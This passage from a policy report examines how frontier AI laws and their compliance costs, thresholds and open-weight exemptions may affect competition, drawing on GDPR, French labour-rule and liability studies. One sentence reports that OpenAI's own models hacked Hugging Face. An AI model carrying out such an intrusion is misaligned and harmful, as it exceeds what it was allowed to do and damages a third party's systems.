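Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. They estimated that complying with the Commerce rule would take 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, they estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that (Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). At the same lawyer's wage, the first year of complying with the RAISE Act would cost $108,000 to $283,000.

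These numbers are weak evidence. No company had complied with either rule, so the chatbots' estimates were not based on a real case, and Rinehart calls such estimates "heroic". The early version of the RAISE Act also required outside audits, which the final version does not. An estimate in hours leaves out an auditor's fee and the computing needed to run tests. Official estimates can be badly wrong too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

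California's legislators had a cost estimate for SB 53 that covered only the state's own spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice would need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. Its analysis gives no figure for developers' costs, even though the bill at that stage would have required them to hire outside auditors from 2030.

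A more ambitious California proposal would create a commission to oversee some frontier companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally funded by fees, assessments and penalties. If ten companies split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million, so a small laboratory would pay much less if the fee were based on revenue.

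*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two widely circulated figures for the EU's AI Act: compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and could add as much as 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the first figure to a 2024 article by Koh and colleagues and applies it only to "some types of AI systems". Neither figure is an estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to meet its obligations.

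The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, according to Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022). Under this method, a company with a tenth of the sales has a tenth of the compliance costs, so the calculation could not have revealed a disadvantage for small firms. Intellera instead modelled a company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in spending on AI research and development. A €400,000 compliance bill would be under 2% of that company's revenue but about 12% of its AI research and development budget.

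### One estimate in detail

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most useful source of cost estimates for frontier models, because it estimates the cost of each kind of work separately. It covers the rules the European Parliament wanted for general-purpose models, which were stricter than most of the alternatives then under negotiation. The totals in the table are based on its assumptions.

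| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A quality system is a company's set of written procedures for checking its own work. The cost of internal evaluations is based on five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, with a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. From the top row to the bottom, investment in the model grows 33-fold, from €61 million to €2 billion, while the compliance cost grows by only 70%. Most of the cost is therefore fixed, as critics of process rules say, though this result comes from assumptions rather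 than company accounts.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, calls the cost "negligible", but that conclusion depends heavily on what it compares the cost with. Its investment figures include the full purchase price of the chips, although a company can use the same chips for later models. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough computing for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. The compliance cost is about 14% of that sum, compared with 0.42% of the investment The Future Society used. A realistic share is somewhere in between, because a developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments.

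The estimate also predates the final Act and its Code of Practice, and it leaves out copyright work, incident reports and security. Security could be the largest omission. Leading companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, so a law may add little to their spending. A newcomer might have to build the same protection from scratch. Under SB 53, how much a large developer must spend on security depends partly on its own choices, because the law requires it to describe its security but sets no minimum.

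Outside audits are just as hard to price. Illinois will not require its first ones until 2028, and the external evaluations in the table are a different service because they test a single model rather than a whole company's compliance. The federal draft would require an audit every six months, so a company's total audit costs could easily be more than twice what they would be under the Illinois rules.

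### Dividing the cost by revenue

If a compliance cost *F* is the same for every company, the burden on a company with yearly revenue *R* is *F/R*. In the table below, *F* is an illustrative $2 million, a little above The Future Society's highest total to allow for some of the costs that total omits. Each company in the table trains one model with 10^26 operations, for which Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at $70 million.

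| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue (*F/R*) | Training cost as a share of revenue | Compliance cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 700% | 2.9% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 14% | 2.9% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.14% | 2.9% |

Critics of process rules compare the cost of compliance with a company's revenue (*F/R*). The smallest company pays 20% of its revenue, which is 5,000 times the largest company's share and more than most businesses earn in profit. Defenders compare the cost of compliance with the cost of training. A company with $10 million in sales that can spend $70 million on a single training run must have wealthy investors, and compliance adds less than 3% to the amount they must provide. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million,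 in which case compliance would add only 2%.

Training is also a fixed cost, and here, at $70 million, it is 35 times the $2 million cost of compliance. Suppose a company expects a model to earn a profit of *π* before subtracting the costs of training, *T*, and compliance, *F*. Without the rule, the company trains the model if *π* is at least *T*. With the rule, *π* has to be at least *T + F*. The rule therefore stops only projects with an expected profit between $70 million and $72 million, and there can't be many of those.

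*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reaches a similar result with a theoretical model. A fixed cost that all suppliers share does not affect which option they choose, unless it is large enough to change who takes part. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), also a theoretical paper, instead lists compliance costs, the scale of frontier models and the difficulty of switching suppliers as factors that can concentrate the industry, but it does not measure how much each contributes.

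The defenders' reply is much weaker for a low threshold. If rental prices have followed the falling cost of chips since 2024, the computing for 10^25 operations now costs about $3 million, and *F* would add two-thirds to that. Staff and experiments make the true share smaller, but the EU has no revenue test to protect a company in this position. At 10^26 operations, the computing would cost about $32 million, and *F* would add about 6%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so *F* is a shrinking share of what the leaders spend. It is a growing share for companies that follow with cheaper computing.

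Under California's SB 53, a company with $10 million in revenue would not face compliance costs of 20% of revenue, because it must file only a short transparency report and reports of critical safety incidents. A company at the law's $500 million threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue. The argument that fixed costs favour large firms is therefore weak against SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, but much stronger against the EU's AI Act.

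*F* may also be higher for small companies. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768, assuming the company's own staff did it. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, and the same work would cost $17,760 at a market rate of $148 an hour. A startup with one model also has to recover the whole cost of its quality system from that model, while a large developer can reuse one system for ten models.

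The same arithmetic applies to rules on use. Rinehart describes the state's estimates for two draft California rules on businesses that use personal data or automated decisions. One would require the 120-hour risk assessment, and the other would require 240 to 360 hours of programming to let consumers opt out. Together they would cost each business between $28,600 and $39,600 in the first year. The Commerce rule's 333 hours would cost about $33,500 at the lawyer's wage, which is within that range. But the California rules could have applied to as many as 52,326 businesses, and the state's economists estimated their first-year total at about $1 billion. The total for the Commerce rule would have been about $500,000.

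### Delay

If a company has to finish its evaluations before it can sell a model, the delay may cost more than the evaluations themselves. The Future Society assumes that evaluations take three months for a 10^24 model and more than five for a 10^26 one. A startup that spends $5 million a month would spend $15 million in three months, over seven times the illustrative *F*, with no new product to sell. A large competitor could cover its expenses with sales of its existing models. The startup's model would also lose ground to newer ones, since the leading capability score rises by about 14 points a year, or three to four points in three months.

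None of the three state laws imposes a waiting period, and a company can do much of its testing during training. Giving the US government 30 days of early access is voluntary. Delay is a bigger risk in the EU. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August to evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it.

### Uncertainty below the threshold

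A company whose model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53, but it must count its compute to know that. The count has to include later training and, for the EU, the compute used to generate synthetic data. California's definition could also change after one of the yearly reviews. In the EU, the same model is well above the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk duties, and a company below the threshold could still face them because the Commission can designate smaller models.

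Some of the uncertainty is about what counts as releasing a model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company only uses internally. There is also uncertainty about who is responsible for a model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that informal open-source projects often could not say who "owns" or "possesses" a model, as the Commerce rule would have required.

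Incident reporting raises similar questions. New York's 72-hour deadline depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A large company's staff lawyers can decide that over a weekend, while a smaller frontier developer would need to find a lawyer quickly. The Commerce estimate counts only the companies that have to report, so it leaves out the cost of finding out that a rule does not apply.

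### Staying just under the line

Compliance costs give companies "economic incentives" to avoid as much of the AI Act as possible, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, while heavy penalties encourage them to obey its letter. A compute threshold makes it easy to do both. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it by a tenth, to 9.9 × 10^25. In the scaling law described earlier, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so the model's loss is multiplied by 0.9^(−0.05), a rise of only about 0.5%. In return, the company saves a tenth of its computing bill and avoids every duty that applies only to frontier models.

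Staying under the threshold sacrifices more performance for a company that wants to compete with the leaders. Training with 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^26, about what Grok 4 used, raises loss by roughly 8%. If small companies stay below the threshold to avoid the rules while large ones accept the cost and exceed it, the threshold protects the leaders from competition. Better algorithms can make up part of the difference, as they have for Anthropic's models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic may have stayed under the threshold to avoid the rules, but McCandlish attributes the lower compute to efficiency, and Anthropic wants the threshold lowered.

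A revenue threshold is harder to exploit. If the heavier duties cost $2 million and a company keeps 10% of its sales as profit, it needs $20 million more in sales to pay for them. A company with $495 million in revenue might delay growth for a few weeks, but it has little reason to stop growing.

Companies might also divide the training between them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers developers who extensively fine-tune an existing model. It proposes counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original training compute, which would cost over $15 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations. It argues that only large organisations could afford this, so the rule would not affect small ones.

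### Costs in contracts

A large developer can try to recover its compliance costs from the companies that build on its models. Each customer's share could be small. If 10,000 business customers split a $2 million bill equally, each would pay $200. Economic theory suggests that a fixed cost shouldn't change a company's prices, because the cost is the same however much it sells. Costs that grow with use, such as monitoring customers' requests for signs of misuse, are more likely to raise prices.

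The terms of the contract probably matter more than the price. A developer that has promised in its safety framework to prevent misuse might require its customers to verify their users, keep logs or submit to inspections. A bank could negotiate those terms, but a ten-person startup would usually have to accept them. The startup would then bear part of the cost of a law that exempts it, and none of the published estimates would include that cost.

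The EU's rules also benefit downstream developers. Providers of general-purpose models must give them technical information that they might otherwise have to find through their own tests or do without.

### How rules could help entrants

Governments can lower the cost of compliance by imposing the same requirements. CSIS finds that the frontier laws it compared share four elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A company subject to *n* such laws pays *F₀ + nf*, where *F₀* is the cost of the shared work and *f* is the cost of the extra work for each law. If *F₀* is $1.5 million and *f* is $100,000, complying with five laws costs $2 million. If the five laws shared no work and each cost $1.6 million, the total would be $8 million.

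The laws have not fully converged. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the act "another unique state standard". A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add rules, so *f* may grow.

Compliance may also help entrants earn customers' trust. A hospital already knows OpenAI's name, but it may send an unfamiliar startup a long list of questions about safety. If 50 customers each sent a questionnaire that took 40 hours to answer, the work would take 2,000 hours, which is within Rinehart's range for the first year of compliance with the RAISE Act. One report in a standard format could replace most of that work. The benefit depends on whether buyers believe the report, and SB 53 lets a company promise very little. An outside audit would be more convincing but cost more. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Ziosi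 et al.) calls for California to strengthen the field of independent evaluators. More evaluators could lower prices for small developers, unless demand grows faster than supply.

Disclosure also gives newcomers free information. The frameworks that large developers must now publish describe how they decide that a model has become dangerous and what they do next. A startup can adapt these methods without repeating the research behind them. Some who are wary of heavier regulation also support transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

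*Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run*, in International Policy Digest, argues that a government that receives regular reports understands the industry better and so can write narrower rules when it needs them. Small companies would benefit if those rules exempted them, but not if the government used its new knowledge to regulate more activities. The order ended before either effect could be observed.

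### What has happened since the duties began

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025 and SB 53 only since January 2026, so there is little evidence on either yet. The best study of withheld releases covers only companies that can easily afford to comply.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses public sources to establish which models arrived late or never, and how far regulation was the reason. Figueiredo (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, reports that 11% of the models were late or never reached the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused most of the regulatory delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed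 any models, but warned that enforcement could change this.

The 11% includes every late or missing release, whatever the cause, so *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) goes too far in attributing all of it to data protection rules.

The UK is a useful comparison because it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The gap of four percentage points amounts to about 15 models in eight years. The AI Act can't explain the whole gap, because its duties on these models applied for only the last ten months of the period. Companies have also cited the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large online platforms, as a reason for caution.

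A withheld release is ambiguous evidence of what compliance costs. Google launched its AI-written search summaries in the United States in May 2024 but held them back in Europe, and Apple and Meta also delayed products there. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the companies said they were being cautious, while many European policymakers suspected them of trying to make the rules look bad. GovAI's sample also leaves out small developers, so the study would not have counted a startup that kept its model out of Europe because of the AI Act.

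*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) includes smaller developers. It searched Hugging Face's public models, datasets and "Spaces" (small applications that run on the site) and found more than 1,500 records that mention the AI Act. On model pages, developers mostly use the Act's language to document their own work. In Spaces, they mostly build tools and guides to the regulation, which could lower the cost of compliance for others. But 1,500 records is a tiny number for a site with millions of models, and the search could not find people who complied without mentioning the Act, ignored it, or decided not to publish. Most models on the site are also far too small to have duties under the Act.

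Large companies do not behave as if disclosure were very expensive. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Whatever OpenAI's motives, the request suggests that a company of its size can easily meet the law's current requirements. The request does not show what stricter ones would cost a smaller competitor.

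European enforcement has only just begun. On September 11, 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Estimates of paperwork costs don't include the risk of a recall, which threatens a larger share of sales at firms with few models. If one model were recalled, a company with a dozen could still sell the others in Europe, while a startup with only one would lose all its European sales.

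No study isolates the effect of either law on the number of companies that enter or leave the market. For the EU, a starting point is Epoch AI's count of twelve developers above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, just before the AI Act's duties began. Comparing this with a later count would not isolate the Act's effect, because rising training costs could also reduce the number, and cheaper computing and the investment boom could increase it even if the Act slowed that growth.

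Researchers would usually separate these causes by comparing companies just above a threshold with similar ones just below it. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, too few for a meaningful comparison around California's $500 million threshold. The EU's 10^25 threshold offers more cases, but researchers would need to know each model's training compute, which many developers keep secret. They would also need compliance costs by company size, starting with hours spent on reports, the price of audits, and security spending that companies would not otherwise have chosen.

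## What happened to competition in other industries under each kind of rule?

AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence, but economists have studied similar rules in older industries. The most useful studies cover websites and apps under the GDPR, French companies near a legal size limit, and medical implants after a wave of lawsuits. Large firms did not always gain an advantage.

### Websites and their suppliers

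A commercial website usually loads code from a dozen or so outside vendors, which sell its advertising space, count its visitors or host its videos. Since May 25, 2018, the GDPR has limited the personal data that sites may share with these vendors, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors of 27,303 popular sites. They scanned each site up to 14 times between May 23 and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France.

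The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. The researchers had no data on prices, so they defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between sites and vendors.

| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
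|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Sites cut the number of vendors they used by about 15% within a week and tended to keep the biggest. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6%. Google and Facebook lost customers too, but the market shrank and Google's share of it grew. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%.

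The index rose by 25 points both on sites with consent software and on sites without it. The sites themselves had chosen the large vendors, perhaps because they thought these were more likely to comply with the law. Economists had instead expected consent pop-ups to favour well-known companies, because people are more willing to share data with a company they recognise. A small vendor could therefore lose business because sites doubted its compliance, even if it could easily afford to comply. This is a different problem from the fixed compliance costs described earlier.

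By the end of the year, overall concentration was back where it started. Of the four largest kinds of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before, by about 6%. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have decided they could safely bring vendors back. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year before the law. The study has no control group, because the GDPR also changed how sites outside Europe behaved, and only one measurement from before the deadline. The drop is convincing evidence of an effect, since three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline, but the later figures are much weaker evidence.

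### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They reported that the number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million, and that the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47%.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so their departure alone had little effect on competition. The apps that were never launched could matter more, because developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. In a model of the market by Janßen and colleagues, users eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps if nobody can predict an app's success, and 17.5% if developers can predict it slightly.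 Both figures assume that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) reply in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that the study mostly measured Google's own removal of outdated apps from its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it removed those whose developers did not update them. In the longer version on the University of Oxford website, they point out that the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day at the end of March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters.

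Some of Janßen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law applies to foreign developers with European users, so it may have driven out apps everywhere, but a purge by Google would produce the same pattern. Apps that requested sensitive data left about twice as often as others, but Google was also removing many of these apps for lacking a privacy policy.

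The evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store. But entry on Google's store kept falling, to about 60,000 apps a quarter in 2020, which could partly reflect a maturing market. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably did lead to the loss of some apps, but the evidence is far too weak to blame it for the loss of a third of them.

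### Where competition held steady or grew

The GDPR made less difference to tracking inside apps. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in how many contained code that sends users' data to other companies. A few large companies dominated this tracking before the GDPR, and the law neither weakened their position nor strengthened it much.

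The best case for a gain in competition comes from a study of app charts in 30 European countries, which one of the researchers summarizes in *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* (Thunderbird School of Global Management, 2024). After the GDPR, foreign apps replaced European ones in about 7% of the top 30 free spots, a change worth roughly $62 million a year. The researchers attribute most of this to a "reassurance effect", in which European users who had been wary of foreign apps became more willing to try them because the law bound every developer.

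This result supports the earlier argument that rules can help an unfamiliar company win customers. But the top 30 apps are already successful, so it is weak evidence about startups. The researchers also think the GDPR made it harder for small firms to enter. The shift would not have made the market much more competitive if most of the gains went to large American companies.

### The French threshold at 50 employees

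A French company that hired its fiftieth employee used to have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and report details of its whole staff to the labour ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured the effect using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, a pattern that did not appear among American firms.

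Their model explains why firms stop growing. A manager of ability *α* with *n* workers produces *αf(n)* and pays each worker a wage *w*. The firm's profit is

*αf(n) − wn* with up to 49 workers

*αf(n) − τwn − F* with 50 or more

where *F* is a fixed cost and *τ* is the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker. Because *τ* applies to the first 49 workers as well as the fiftieth, one more hire can be very expensive. In one of their illustrations, the rules add just 1% to labour costs plus a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage. That is enough to make every firm choose either at most 49 workers or at least 60.

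Garicano and colleagues estimate from the distribution of firms that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, or slightly more than one extra salary for a firm with 50 workers. Small firms gained the most, because larger firms hired fewer people, which pushed wages down, and small firms paid those lower wages without having to follow the rules. If wages can adjust freely, small firms' profits in the model rise by about 7%, while wages and large firms' profits each fall by more than 1%.

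The threshold therefore had the opposite effect of what critics of process rules usually predict. It was still costly, because productive firms that could have challenged larger ones stayed small. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. The bulge at 49 employees is visible in the raw data, but the GDP figures depend on the model. More than half of the 3.4% comes from assumptions about French wages.

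In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether the same threshold discouraged innovation. The study covers 182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*, and uses patents to measure innovation. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Since firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the researchers also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

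Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the reduction came from firms above the 50-employee threshold, which innovated less because the rules took a share of the gains from growing. The rules reduced minor improvements but not radical innovation, because a firm that expected to cross the threshold had reason to aim for a breakthrough that would take it far beyond 50 employees. They add that they measured only the rules' drawbacks, and that people who value job security highly might still think the rules worthwhile.

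### Which firms spend the most on compliance

In American data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, contrary to what the fixed-cost argument implies. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) combined records of the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill pays for following government rules. Between 2002 and 2014 the average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work. The total for 2014 was $239 billion.

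Middle-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang find that firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more of their wage bill on compliance than the smallest firms, and about 18% more than the largest. An earlier version put both gaps at nearly 40%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. This is probably because many laws exempt small firms, while the largest can spread fixed costs over more workers.

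The estimates leave out work that firms pay outsiders to do. According to the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing in industry surveys. Those are averages, and the share is probably higher for the smallest firms, because a firm of ten people is more likely than a bank to rely on an outside lawyer. The data also exclude people who never started a company because of the rules.

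### Lawsuits over medical implants

Research on output rules has focused on liability. In the 1980s a small American company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, which broke down inside patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars on them, although the Teflon in each implant cost only a few cents. In the early 1990s DuPont and other large suppliers stopped or severely restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that shields most such suppliers.

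Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the consequences using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Innovation in implants fell sharply after the lawsuits, but patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny market for the chemical companies, so they could leave it at little cost. The implant makers, including those that nobody had sued, lost their supply of materials.

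The study covers one unusual episode and measures innovation, not prices or the number of firms. It shows that liability can harm companies further down a supply chain, but not that the surviving companies gain market power. A large implant maker could probably find and test a new material more easily than a small one, which would give it an advantage, but the study doesn't test this.

Ordinary lawsuits against device makers had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new products at leading medical device firms. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products in the category of device involved, so the competitors did not simply take over the defendant's market. Other categories were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less. Because the sample contains only leading firms,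 Galasso and Luo cannot show whether small ones suffered more.

Bans and restrictions can protect established firms without any lawsuit. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that limits on advertising made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated, presumably because new brands had no way to become known. An output rule of that kind costs almost nothing to obey, so its effect on competition would not show up in compliance budgets.

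### How far these results carry over to AI

The GDPR, which opponents of AI process rules often cite, covers almost every firm that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a handful of companies. Compliance costs can't drive a startup out of the market if the law exempts it. The GDPR's duties concern process, but they apply because of what a firm does with data, so it is much closer to Colorado's law on automated decisions or the EU's rules on high-risk uses than to the frontier laws.

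Under those laws, a landlord or a bank that has to answer for the software it uses may pick a well-known supplier to be safe, as websites did in 2018. Small AI vendors would then lose customers because of a rule on use. The same could happen under a frontier law if customers came to see a published safety framework as a mark of quality that exempt startups lacked. But customers would have less reason to insist on one, because the law would not hold them responsible for the model.

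The French threshold is a better guide to laws that apply above a certain level of revenue or compute. The main difference is that the French duties cost more as a firm grew, while the cost of publishing a framework is mostly fixed. For a company with $500 million in revenue and a $150 million payroll, the illustrative $2 million compliance cost used earlier would be about 1.3% of payroll, a little over half the French burden of 2.3%. If the company grew tenfold, its share would fall to 0.13%, while a French firm's would stay the same. Most of the innovation loss that Aghion and colleagues found came from this continuing burden on growth, so little of it should occur under the current state laws.

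California's SB 27 could also give companies a reason to stay below a regulatory threshold, because its percentage cap on research computing would restrict a company above the threshold however large it grew. A developer with a sufficiently large model that spends $950 million a year on research could avoid the cap by keeping that spending below $1 billion. If the bill passes in that form, some companies will probably stay just under the threshold, and they would be the ones closest to catching up with the leaders.

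Staying below a compute threshold is also easier than staying below a limit on staff, because an AI developer can cut a training run by a tenth and lose very little performance, while a French firm had to give up growth. Some developers may respond by working harder on efficient algorithms, as French firms near the threshold shifted towards labour-saving inventions. The French government counted employees, but many AI developers keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders couldn't easily detect bunching below a compute threshold.

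Trebbi and colleagues' finding about middle-sized firms fits the American frontier laws well, because the heaviest relative burden falls on the company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU has no such threshold, so the heaviest relative burden there falls on the smallest company that trains a model above 10^25 operations. The American average is a poor guide to the EU because it partly reflects exemptions that the EU's rules do not offer.

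Under rules on what AI produces, a developer that releases open weights is in the position closest to DuPont's. Like DuPont, it supplies a general-purpose material for little or no money, can't supervise what others make from it, and has far more money than most of the people who might misuse it. DuPont withdrew even though it usually won in court, so the cost of lawsuits alone might lead developers to stop releasing weights. The small companies that build on those weights would then suffer most, as the implant makers did.

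DuPont could refuse to sell to implant makers and keep its other customers, but someone who publishes weights for anyone to download can avoid the risk only by withholding the model from everybody. This makes the threat to innovation larger for AI. The damage would come more slowly, though, because implant makers needed a steady supply of polymer, while companies that have already downloaded a model can keep using it as it falls behind, even if the developer stops releasing new ones. A court might also see a model that wrote working attack code as much more directly involved in the harm than a piece of Teflon, in which case AI developers would lose more often than DuPont did.

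## How does each kind of rule affect developers who release open weights?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor, repair or withdraw other people's copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes responsibility for later use as "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for such developers.

Many developers who release open weights earn nothing from the model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that open models are often research artefacts rather than products ready for use, so there may be no sales to pay for compliance. Other open models come from large companies such as Meta and Alibaba, which can afford compliance but have no more control over published weights than a small developer has. An exemption for developers with little revenue would therefore reduce the financial burden on small developers without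 addressing the lack of control.

An open-weight model may also have no single owner. Volunteers in several countries can train a model together without forming a company, and a modified model has several makers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warns that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists as an open question how to track safety documents automatically through these steps.

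### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on their models, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* explains these exemptions, which are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

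The European Commission (2025) set out the conditions in its guidelines, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* calls them stringent. They concern the licence, money and publication:

- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a limit on how many users a product may have.
- The developer may not charge for the model, for example by giving it to academics and selling licences to businesses. It may sell optional extras such as support.
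- The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The training data need not be.

Many models described as open source fail the first condition. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those models would probably fail too. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement (*What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*).

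The exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold, so Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify even with a freer licence. DeepSeek's R1 is probably below the threshold and has one of the most permissive licences in software. A nonprofit that raised enough money to train a model above the threshold would have to meet every duty, including reporting serious incidents involving copies it can't observe.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

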